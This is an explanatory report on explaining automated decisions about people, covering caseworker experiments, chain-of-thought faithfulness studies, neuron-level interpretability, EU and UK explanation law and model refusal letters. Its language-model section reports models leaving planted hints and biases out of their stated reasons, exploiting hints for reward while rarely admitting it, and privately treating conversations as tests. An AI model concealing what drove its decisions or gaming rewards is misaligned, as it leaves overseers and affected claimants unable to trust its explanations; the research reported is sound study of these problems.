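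Counsellors made worse decisions when SHAP displayed an input that conflicted with their beliefs. For example, the model tended to predict a higher risk for people with a college education, whereas a counsellor might well expect the opposite. Wan and colleagues think that such an input draws attention away from the rest of the file. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), which reports an experiment with the same task, found that counsellors became more confident when SHAP named causes they already believed in. There were only six job centres, so differences between them could account for some of the results. Still, both findings suggest that an explanation's effect depends partly on what the official already thinks.

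Officials can sometimes catch wrong scores without any explanation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a fault in the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives child-welfare call workers a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, the software wrongly recorded some inputs as zero, so some families got the wrong score, though most of the errors were small.

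The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of families whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were less successful at compensating for scores that were too high, except in the top range. In that range, the county's rules called for an investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66% of these cases overall, and 57% of those in which the correct score would not have triggered the rule.

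The workers need not have noticed the software fault to recognise a worrying case, whatever the score. They heard the call and could look up the family's records, which still held the correct information. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros. But it might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records, and so led them to miss more of the errors.

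A randomised trial in Colorado also found benefits from an unexplained score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children reported to a county's child protection service between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of social workers could see a risk score for randomly selected families. The teams knew what went into the score, but not why a particular child's score was high or low.

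Children whose families' scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, or simply pick those with the highest scores. The model used family history but not the latest allegation, and the teams' notes suggest that having a summary of the history let them focus more on information the model lacked. Grimon and Mills did not test a version with explanations, which might have improved the results further or made them worse.

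Caseworkers do much worse when they can't easily check the advice. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food benefits. A control group of 31 worked alone and answered 49% correctly. The other 94 saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot. The researchers set the accuracy of these suggestions between 53% and 100%.

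The most accurate chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy to 76%. But on 35 questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 38% without a suggestion to about 19% with one. On the easiest of these questions, it fell from 75% to 30%. Caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). The suggestions were answers about benefit rules, not explanations of risk scores, and the researchers had asked participants not to look anything up. The experiment therefore shows how people handle advice they can't verify, and an official who gets a score without the records behind it can't verify it either.

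An agency could test its own explanations in a similar way. It could take closed cases, change an input in some to make the score wrong, and randomly assign officials to see either the score alone or the score with its explanation. All the officials would have the original records. The agency should count both the wrong scores each group catches and the correct ones it overrules, since officials who rejected every score would catch all the errors. It could also ask some officials to record their own judgment before seeing the score, as in the apartment experiment.

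## Language models and the reasons they state

The models described so far take a fixed list of inputs and return a number or a category. A *large language model*, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, takes text and returns text. Developers train it on huge amounts of writing to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions. A benefit office could give such a model a person's whole file and ask whether to refer the case for investigation and why. The model's stated reasons would usually read well, but they might have little to do with what produced the recommendation.

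### What changes when the input is text

An auditor could list the 315 inputs of Rotterdam's model, but there is no such list for a language model that reads a file of letters, payslips and caseworkers' notes. A claimant's age might appear as a date of birth, in a phrase such as "just finished school", or not at all. The wording and order of the documents can also affect the model's answer, and so can the office's instructions to it.

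Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that an outside supplier often controls a model's training, data and design. Public offices can therefore adopt these models without specialist staff, but they may be tempted to rely on the supplier's general test results instead of testing the model on their own work. New York City did too little local testing of its MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside suppliers' models and wrongly suggested to business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

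MyCity gave general advice and did not assess anyone's case. Its mistake about tips was fairly easy to prove because anyone could compare the advice with the law, but there is no published answer to whether an office should investigate a particular claimant.

The same file can also produce different recommendations, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the explanations can vary between runs too, so a single run is not firm evidence that an explanation is faithful.

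Checking a model's stated reasons against the file can show that they are accurate, but not that they led to the recommendation. Suppose a model recommends investigating a claimant because of a new bank account and a change of income. Both facts may be correct and relevant, yet the recommendation may have come from a colleague's note elsewhere in the file that says "something feels off here". *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. To find out what caused a recommendation, someone has to change the file and see whether the recommendation changes.

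### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers often test stated reasons by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question:

1. They ask the question without the hint and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. They keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer.
4. They check whether the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering, acknowledges the hint.

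*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes 2023 experiments in which Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, for example by giving worked examples in which the positions of the correct answers followed a pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. Guo and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which only 1 of 426 explanations for biased answers acknowledged the bias.

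Developers have since trained *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested two of them with six types of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete. In another part of the study, models learned during training to exploit hints for a higher reward but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

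Young repeated the six-hint test in 2026 on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. A model's developer and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. For all the models combined, the rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and next lowest for hints that invited the model to agree with the user (53.9%). A colleague's suspicion in a benefit file is similar to the second type of hint.

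These percentages depend partly on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models or studies therefore mean little.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress mention of it in the final answer. The final answers may instead simply be shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, an office that keeps only the final answers loses many of the acknowledgements.

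### Hidden influences on decisions about people

Exam questions with planted hints are unlike most casework. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on three more realistic tasks: approving loans, choosing job applicants to interview and admitting students. They made two versions of each application that differed in only one detail, and looked for facts that changed decisions without appearing among the models' stated reasons.

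In one test, researchers added a sentence about religious affiliation to 2,500 artificial loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, although their finances were the same. Where the decision changed, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one such pair, the reasoning described the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in the rejected version and as outweighed by good credit in the approved one. An official who read either explanation alone would probably have found it reasonable.

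Most of the hidden effects the researchers found in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points, and they often favoured women or applicants with names associated with Black Americans. For many other combinations of fact and model, the fact appeared in the reasoning too often for the researchers to count its influence as hidden.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found that their explanations omitted some factors that substantially changed their decisions.

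### When stated reasons help

An explanation can leave out a small influence and still describe the main one. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, then asked about a similar patient who differed in one or two respects. Other language models predicted the second answer, with and without seeing the explanation of the first.

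The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy each explanation provided. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% provides 5 of the 20 possible points, or 25%. The measured figures ranged from 11% to 37%, so the explanations contained useful information but left out a good deal.

In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. For example, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to go straight, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

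Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those another model wrote for the same answers, which they take as evidence of some self-knowledge. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour and each other's. They found that the models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The tasks and models differed between the studies, so both results could be right.

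The omissions may occur because models can put only part of their processing into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that a model can report a limited set of its internal representations, while much more of its processing is automatic. The problem may be growing, since Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

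A model's stated reasons may also stop matching its behaviour after the supplier changes it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a small model that predicted diabetes. It answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning correctly named glucose as the deciding factor. After training to shorten its reasoning, it still named glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. A public body that had checked the first version could not assume that its findings applied to the second.

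### Attribution over words

Shapley values can also divide a language model's result, such as the probability of the answer "refer", among the words in its input. But a letter of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 possible sets of tokens, a number with 302 digits, while the number for Rotterdam's inputs has 95. Guo and colleagues consider exact calculation infeasible for language models, so analysts have to rely on sampling.

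Even a precise estimate can be hard to interpret. Removing "not" from "has not moved house" reverses a fact instead of hiding it. If the file mentions a house move in three places, removing one mention may change nothing because the other two remain.

Grouping the words into facts makes the method more manageable. Ten facts form 1,024 sets. If the analyst can see only the model's answers and needs 30 runs per set to estimate how often it recommends a referral, the calculation takes 30,720 runs. Testing the original file and ten versions that each change one fact takes 330 runs, at 30 per file.

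### Looking inside the model

Some researchers set aside the stated reasons and study the network itself. Thompson, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) outline two steps. The first is to look for *features*, patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to something recognisable, such as a mention of a bank. The second is to trace the *circuits* through which features affect one another and the output. To check a proposed circuit, a researcher can switch off part of it and see whether the answer changes.

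Researchers have often trained a second network, such as a *sparse autoencoder*, to find a model's features, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Several teams now dispute that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits using the neurons directly.

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on how strictly one defines a single job.

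In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published in November from a research programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron responds to unrelated subjects, including the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name "John" each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Changing a model's answer about a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but most of them represented concepts related to that fact.

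If these findings hold up, researchers will be able to describe the parts of a network more easily. They will still have to work out how those parts combined to produce a particular answer, which may involve many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in one model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same increase in error in 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

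Other researchers are more sceptical. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity help explain ordinary behaviour. Another AI model read a conversation and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter the response. None of the three tools, which included sparse autoencoders, improved its predictions. Another of the tools, the *natural language autoencoder*, turns internal activity into a written description. These descriptions almost always mentioned both the changed fact and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly linked the two as cause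 and effect in only 0.6% of the cases where the change had an effect.

That test did not allow tools to switch parts of the network off, so it provides little evidence about circuit tracing. Internal tools can also suggest hypotheses worth testing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used their tool to find signs that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating some conversations as tests, although the model's written output did not mention this.

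None of this work can yet reliably explain why a language model recommended investigating a particular claimant. The leading teams now focus less on complete explanations. Lindsey describes a move at Anthropic towards more immediate safety problems, and in December 2025 Smith reported a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Most of these methods require access to the neural network itself, so a public body that can use a model only through its supplier's website could not apply them.

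### Rerunning the case

An office can still test what affects the recommendation by adapting the earlier what-if test. It changes one fact in the file, runs each version many times because the model's answers vary, and compares the results.

Karvonen and colleagues used this method to explain why the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 runs. Two quantities in the code had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2.

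Most differences will be smaller, so the office has to allow for chance. Suppose a model recommends referral in 60% of runs when a claimant's file mentions a recent house move and in 40% of runs when it doesn't. The last column below gives the approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference, the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the results.

| Runs of each version | Referrals with the move | Referrals without it | Plausible difference, in percentage points |
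|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | −23 to +63 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | +6 to +34 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | +16 to +24 |

Ten runs of each version provide almost no evidence of whether changing the file affects the referral rate. If an office ran the same file in two batches of ten, and the true referral rate was 50%, the batches would differ by two or more referrals about half the time. Two batches of 100 would differ by 20 or more only about six times in 1,000.

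The office also has to allow for the number of facts it tests. If it tests 20 facts that have no effect and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, it should expect about one false alarm. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which gives a limit of 0.25%. The result from 100 runs, at about 0.6%, would exceed that limit, so the office would need more runs.

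Changing a fact also changes the wording, which can itself affect the answer, so the office should run another version that states the same fact in different words. If "moved house in May" gives 60 referrals in 100 and "changed address in May" gives 42, much of the apparent effect of the move may come from the phrasing.

Even a clear result shows only the chance of a referral and can't establish what caused a particular one. The house move raised the chance from about 40% to 60%, but the claimant might have received the same recommendation without it, and another run of the original file might have given a different one.

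An auditor who wants to know how a fact affects claimants in general should test many files, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Suppose the auditor runs 1,000 files once with the fact and once without it, and the recommendation changes in 100 of them. In 65 of these, the model recommends referral only with the fact, and in 35 only without it. If the fact had no effect, the changes should split about evenly, and by McNemar's test a split at least this uneven would occur about four times in 1,000. The fact increases referrals by 30 in 1,000, or 3 percentage points, an effect that tests on a single file could easily miss.

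All these tests require the same model version, instructions and settings that produced the original recommendation. An office therefore needs to record all three for each case and make sure its supplier keeps the old version available.

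## Explaining a decision to the person affected

An auditor can run thousands of tests on a model, but the person it scored usually gets only a letter. What the letter must include depends on where the person lives and how much an official took part in the decision. The main duties in the European Union and the United Kingdom are as follows.

| Provision | Decisions it covers | What the person can ask for | Start date |
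|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 15 and 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, and usually human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | 25 May 2018 |
| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | Decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, even if an official takes them | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably 2 August 2026, possibly 2 December 2027 |
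| Article 22C of the UK GDPR | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, human intervention, and a chance to comment and contest | 5 February 2026 |

### Scores that count as decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which the EU's highest court quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Public bodies usually rely on a law instead, and that law must then provide the safeguards. Claimants therefore need to check national legislation as well as the GDPR.

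The right to "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the regulation's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Article 15, which is binding, grants a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA had told a woman, OQ, her score and described its method in broad terms. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and refused to say which facts it had used or how it weighted them. If only a bank's refusal of a loan counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the bank could say it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

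The court closed this gap. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court observed that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it.

### The procedure and principles actually applied

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found in 2019 that this did not let CK understand the score.

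Suppose a score is the sum of an age rating and an address rating, each from 1 to 5 and multiplied by ten. The weights are equal, but someone rated 5 for age and 1 for address gets 50 points for age and only 10 for address. The address rating holds their score down, but they would not learn this from being told that the two ratings are weighted equally.

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK nothing more, yet the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought that the company had done enough. CK went back to court. An expert whom the court appointed listed the minimum that the company should disclose:

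- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the formula
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the information.

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. Sending them only an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. A detailed description of every step isn't enough either, according to datenrecht, a site on data-protection law. A formula may help an expert acting for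 the person, but the institution must also provide an explanation.

The word "actually" matters for post-hoc explanations, because a surrogate model can match most decisions without describing the procedure that the institution applied.

The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a what-if test, but the institution runs it and chooses the changes. Stewart notes that the SCHUFA ruling did not address whether people may test a system themselves, and the press release on the later case mentions no such right.

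An institution that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access that would compromise a trade secret.

### When an official signs the decision

Article 86 of the AI Act applies even if an official makes the final decision. It covers, among others, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. The explanations it requires must be "clear and meaningful", according to *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026).

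The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act is open to argument. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU later postponed the Chapter III rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. On a literal reading, the postponement does not appear to cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so the right already applies. An agency could reply that Chapter III also contains the test for which systems are high-risk, so no system counts as high-risk until that test applies. A public body would be safer preparing explanations now.

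The right to an explanation under both EU laws covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. When a score only selects claimants for a visit, as the French one does, an agency may argue that the visit has neither kind of effect.

The UK's Article 22C leaves a wider gap. Suppose a model recommends refusing a claim and an official signs the refusal. If the official read the file and could have decided otherwise, the safeguards do not apply, even if the recommendation influenced the result. If the official approves every recommendation without looking, they should apply, but the claimant cannot easily find out which happened. The SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and does not bind British courts. Benefit claimants may still have rights to reasons and an appeal, but those rights concern the official's decision and may not cover the model's recommendation.

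How often officials depart from a model's recommendations is useful evidence of their involvement, but it is not conclusive, because officials should agree with good recommendations. A better test is to plant wrong scores in closed cases, as suggested earlier. Stewart argues that an institution should have to justify a score's sensitivity to irrelevant changes even if it says a human reached the same conclusion independently. The score's faults matter if it influenced the human, and otherwise the institution should explain why it uses the model.

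Under the EU rulings, the institution has to explain the score, but American due-process law can lead to a different remedy. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district used a company's secret formula to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low ratings. The teachers could not recalculate their scores. A federal court allowed their due-process claim to proceed and reasoned that the proper remedy for such a violation would be to overturn the district's policy and let the company keep its formula secret.

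### Changing one's situation or contesting the decision

People want explanations for two purposes. Some accept a decision and want to know how to get a better one next time, which researchers call *recourse*. Others think the decision was wrong and want to overturn it, which is *contestation*.

A person seeking recourse needs to know about things they can change, such as sending forms on time, while a complaint of discrimination usually depends on things they can't easily change, such as age or race. Huang and Grote conclude that a single counterfactual explanation cannot be expected to serve both purposes.

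Freiesleben and colleagues use the institution's own standards to judge whether a decision was wrong. Suppose a benefit office refuses an advance payment to anyone with more than a 50% chance of failing to repay it. The model puts an applicant's risk at 60%, but only 30% of people with the same true details fail to repay. The refusal is then wrong by the office's own rule. In a stronger sense, a refusal is also wrong if the applicant would have repaid, even if most similar people would have defaulted. When the office makes its decision, nobody can observe whether the applicant would repay.

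### Errors somewhere nearby

A surprising counterfactual or LIME slope may reveal an error in someone else's case. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German loan data and found an applicant whom the tree rejected for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted for one of 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight, so asking for more appeared to improve the applicant's chances.

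The tree clearly has a fault, but the fault may be the acceptance at 1,382. Their mathematical proof uses a similar case. Suppose a lender approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, and its model doubles the true chance for people below that level. An applicant with a true chance of 20% is estimated at 40% and correctly refused, while one with a true chance of 26% is estimated at 52% and wrongly approved. The first applicant can show that the model treats two similar people differently, but correcting the error would only take the loan away from the second.

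Anchors, which are rules that lead the model to the same result for most people who satisfy them, have a similar limit. An anchor might show that the model rejects nearly everyone who wants a long loan, while experience suggests that people with large savings should always get one. If the applicant has large savings and experience is right, the refusal is wrong, but the savings are enough to show this without the anchor. If the applicant has no savings, the conflict between the anchor and experience concerns other people and doesn't show that this refusal is wrong.

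The decision tree in the loan example was a weak model. The researchers set no limit on its depth, and it classified 68% of unseen applicants correctly, when approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The logical point does not depend on the model's quality, but the example is little evidence of how often a well-tested model would behave so oddly.

### Three grounds for overturning a decision

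Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to reverse a decision.

One ground for challenging a decision is a wrong input. An office may hold an outdated employment record, or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the person proves the correct value and the model then gives a different result, the office cannot defend its original decision without doubting the model it relies on. To use this ground, people need to see their recorded inputs and have the model rerun with the corrected ones, as would have helped Glenn Rodríguez.

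Equally good models can weight the inputs differently and disagree about the same person. Suppose a public office trains its model 100 times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 60 of the resulting models refuse an applicant while 40 accept. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 models are wrong about this person. If the office had no reason to prefer the model it uses, it ran at least a 40% risk of picking a wrong one.

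Agreement between the models is much less informative. If all 100 refuse, the minimum risk falls to zero, but they may share a fault, such as misleading training records. Small sets of models also understate the risk. If such models split evenly overall, a random pair will agree half the time, so estimates based on pairs will average 25% instead of 50%. The researchers want offices to select the models at random and without regard to the applicant's file. Even a 60-40 split seems a better reason for an official to review the decision than for automatic approval, because the majority may be right.

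The remaining ground is evidence that the model never considered. Suppose 100 applicants for an advance have identical files, and 60 of them will fail to repay. An office with a 50% limit refuses them all and is wrong about the 40 who would have repaid. Suppose also that 40 applicants can show a signed job offer, and only 4 of them will fail to repay. If the office approves only those with offers, it will be wrong about those 4 and about the 4 people without offers who would have repaid. Errors fall from 40 to 8.

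Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that using extra evidence in the best possible way never increases the expected number of errors. The proof applies to a limit of 50%, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. At other limits, the office would have to count the worse kind of error more heavily. In practice, the office has no model that considers job offers, so the applicant has to persuade an official that the offer matters.

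The researchers argue that people in the EU may already have a right to all this evidence. The GDPR supports this most clearly for inputs, since people can obtain a copy of their data, and for new evidence, since Article 22 lets them express their point of view. The argument is weaker for disagreement between models. It rests partly on general language in the preamble about using appropriate statistical procedures and minimising errors, which does not mention training alternative models.

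### The case for counterfactuals

Huang and Grote set a lower standard for a successful challenge by distinguishing evidence that should overturn a decision from evidence that should trigger a review. The applicant who could have got the loan by asking for 38 more has a strong case for a review, though not necessarily for the loan.

Counterfactuals are also most useful for a complaint that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside, that the model relied on an input it should not have used. An applicant who can show that the model would have accepted them if their race alone had been different does not have to prove that they would have repaid the loan. In Huang and Grote's view, the applicant can rely on this counterfactual even if a smaller change to another input would also have reversed the decision.

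Other discrimination cases need more evidence than a counterfactual provides. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, did badly on employers' personality tests and did not get the jobs. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have led to an interview. Behm would still have to show that his disorder explained the result and was not relevant enough to the work.

A model may also respond only to a combination of traits. It might reject a Black woman, even if either her race or her sex alone were changed, but accept a white man with the same record. With *n* yes-or-no traits there are 2^*n* − 1 combinations of changes, or 31 for five traits and 63 for six. Stewart proposes a limit of 50 tests per person, which would cover every combination of five traits but not six. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow testing only through a licensed representative, because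 people might otherwise learn to evade the system. Many benefit claimants would probably face that restriction.

Counterfactuals can also help people find relevant evidence that the model did not use. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a man has a high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not have if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But this man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual gives him a reason to mention his diagnosis, though it does not prove that the prediction is wrong.

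He would need medical knowledge to make the connection. Huang and Grote therefore regard counterfactuals as inadequate on their own, and want case workers to help people choose which changes to test and interpret the results. This help would cost money, and repeated tests could reveal private information or let someone reconstruct the model.

Stewart's survey of legal cases gives some reason to doubt that an explanation alone is enough for a case to succeed. Among completed cases where people had access to evidence about the system, the success rate was 94% both with a detailed explanation and with none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no such access failed. Four cases is a very small sample, and the survey's selection problems apply here too.

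### Matching methods to the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues scored ten explanation methods against the AI Act's requirements. They interpret Article 86 as requiring explanations of individual decisions that include the inputs that mattered and no others, stay stable under small changes, and are short. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties and combined the relevant ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

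SHAP scored highest for Article 86, at 0.80, followed by anchors at 0.68 and RuleSHAP, which combines SHAP with simple rules, at 0.67. DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, also gets 0.67 under the same formula. LIME gets 0.40.

SHAP's lead depends on top marks on two criteria: whether it includes every input that matters and whether it leaves out the rest. Those marks are hard to defend for SHAP in general, since the conditional version can credit inputs the model never uses. If SHAP had received 3 out of 5 on both, its overall score would be 0.67, slightly below that of anchors. Sovrano and colleagues found that their rankings held when they changed the importance of each legal requirement, but that test did not vary the ratings. ChatGPT produced the first set of ratings, although the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature.

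They warn that the scores do not prove compliance. Article 86 also requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which no method that examines only the model can provide. The office has to say who saw the score, what else they read and whether they could overrule it.

### A refusal letter in two versions

Suppose the benefit office uses the earlier model that gives 30 points for 12 or more months of unemployment and 5 for each late form. It refuses an advance payment to anyone with at least 40 points, unless an official decides otherwise. An applicant with 30 months of unemployment and three late forms scores 45. A weak letter might read:

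> We have carefully considered your application, but we cannot offer you an advance payment. Our system gave equal weight to all relevant factors and found that your risk was too high. The main reason was your employment history. If you send your forms on time, we will approve your next application. A member of staff confirmed this decision. Our method is confidential, so we cannot tell you more.

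| Claim in the weak letter | What the office would need to prove it |
|---|---|
| It considered the application carefully | A record of what the official read |
| The factors had equal weight | A definition of "weight" and the points for each input, which here would contradict the claim |
| The risk was too high | The score, the limit, and evidence that scores above the limit predict failure to repay |
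| Employment history was the main reason | A stated measure of importance; by points it is true, but fewer late forms would also have changed the result |
| Forms sent on time will lead to approval | Proof that the old late forms will stop counting and that nothing else will change |
| A member of staff confirmed the decision | Evidence that this person could have decided otherwise |
| The method is confidential | In the EU, a ruling from the authority or a court on what the office may withhold |

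A sound letter makes narrower claims:

> We have refused your application because a computer model gave you a risk score of 45, and we normally refuse an advance at 40 or more. The model used two facts about you. Your 30 months of unemployment added 30 points, and your three late forms added 15. With one late form, your score would have been 35, and with less than 12 months of unemployment it would have been 15. These figures explain this decision and are not a promise that we will approve a later application. An official with the power to approve the payment read your file and found no reason to depart from the score. We trained 50 comparable models, and 9 of them would have put you below the limit. If either fact is wrong, you can send us proof, and we will correct it, run the same model again and tell you the new result. You can also send evidence that the model does not use, such as a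 job offer, and a different official will review the decision.

| Sentence | What the office would need to prove it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The stored score, the model version and the written rule for refusals |
| 2 | The model file, and the same score recalculated from it |
| 3 | Two runs of that version, each with only the stated input changed |
| 4 | Nothing further, since it only limits what sentence 3 claims |
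| 5 | Notes from the time of the decision, and evidence that officials do overrule scores |
| 6 | The 50 models, and a record that the office chose them without regard to this file |
| 7 | A working copy of the model, and a procedure for correcting records |
| 8 | A reviewer with authority to change the result, and records of reviews that did |

An office with a model like Rotterdam's could not write the second sentence so simply. It could enclose a list of the recorded inputs and report how changing some of them in the claimant's file affected the model's output. If it quoted SHAP values, it would also have to include the details listed earlier, such as the reference population. The claimant could still use the letter to correct a mistake, but would probably need help to judge whether the office had tested the right inputs.

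## Whether an opaque model is accurate enough to justify its use

An office that uses an opaque model cannot easily write a letter as specific as the sound example above. The office may argue that claimants gain more from the model's accuracy than they lose by not getting clear reasons. That depends partly on how much more accurate the model is than the best readable alternative, which the office can measure. Researchers have often found little or no difference in accuracy between opaque and readable models on records about people.

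### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that agencies making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She considers it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least for well-prepared tabular data whose variables have clear meanings, such as age and number of arrests.

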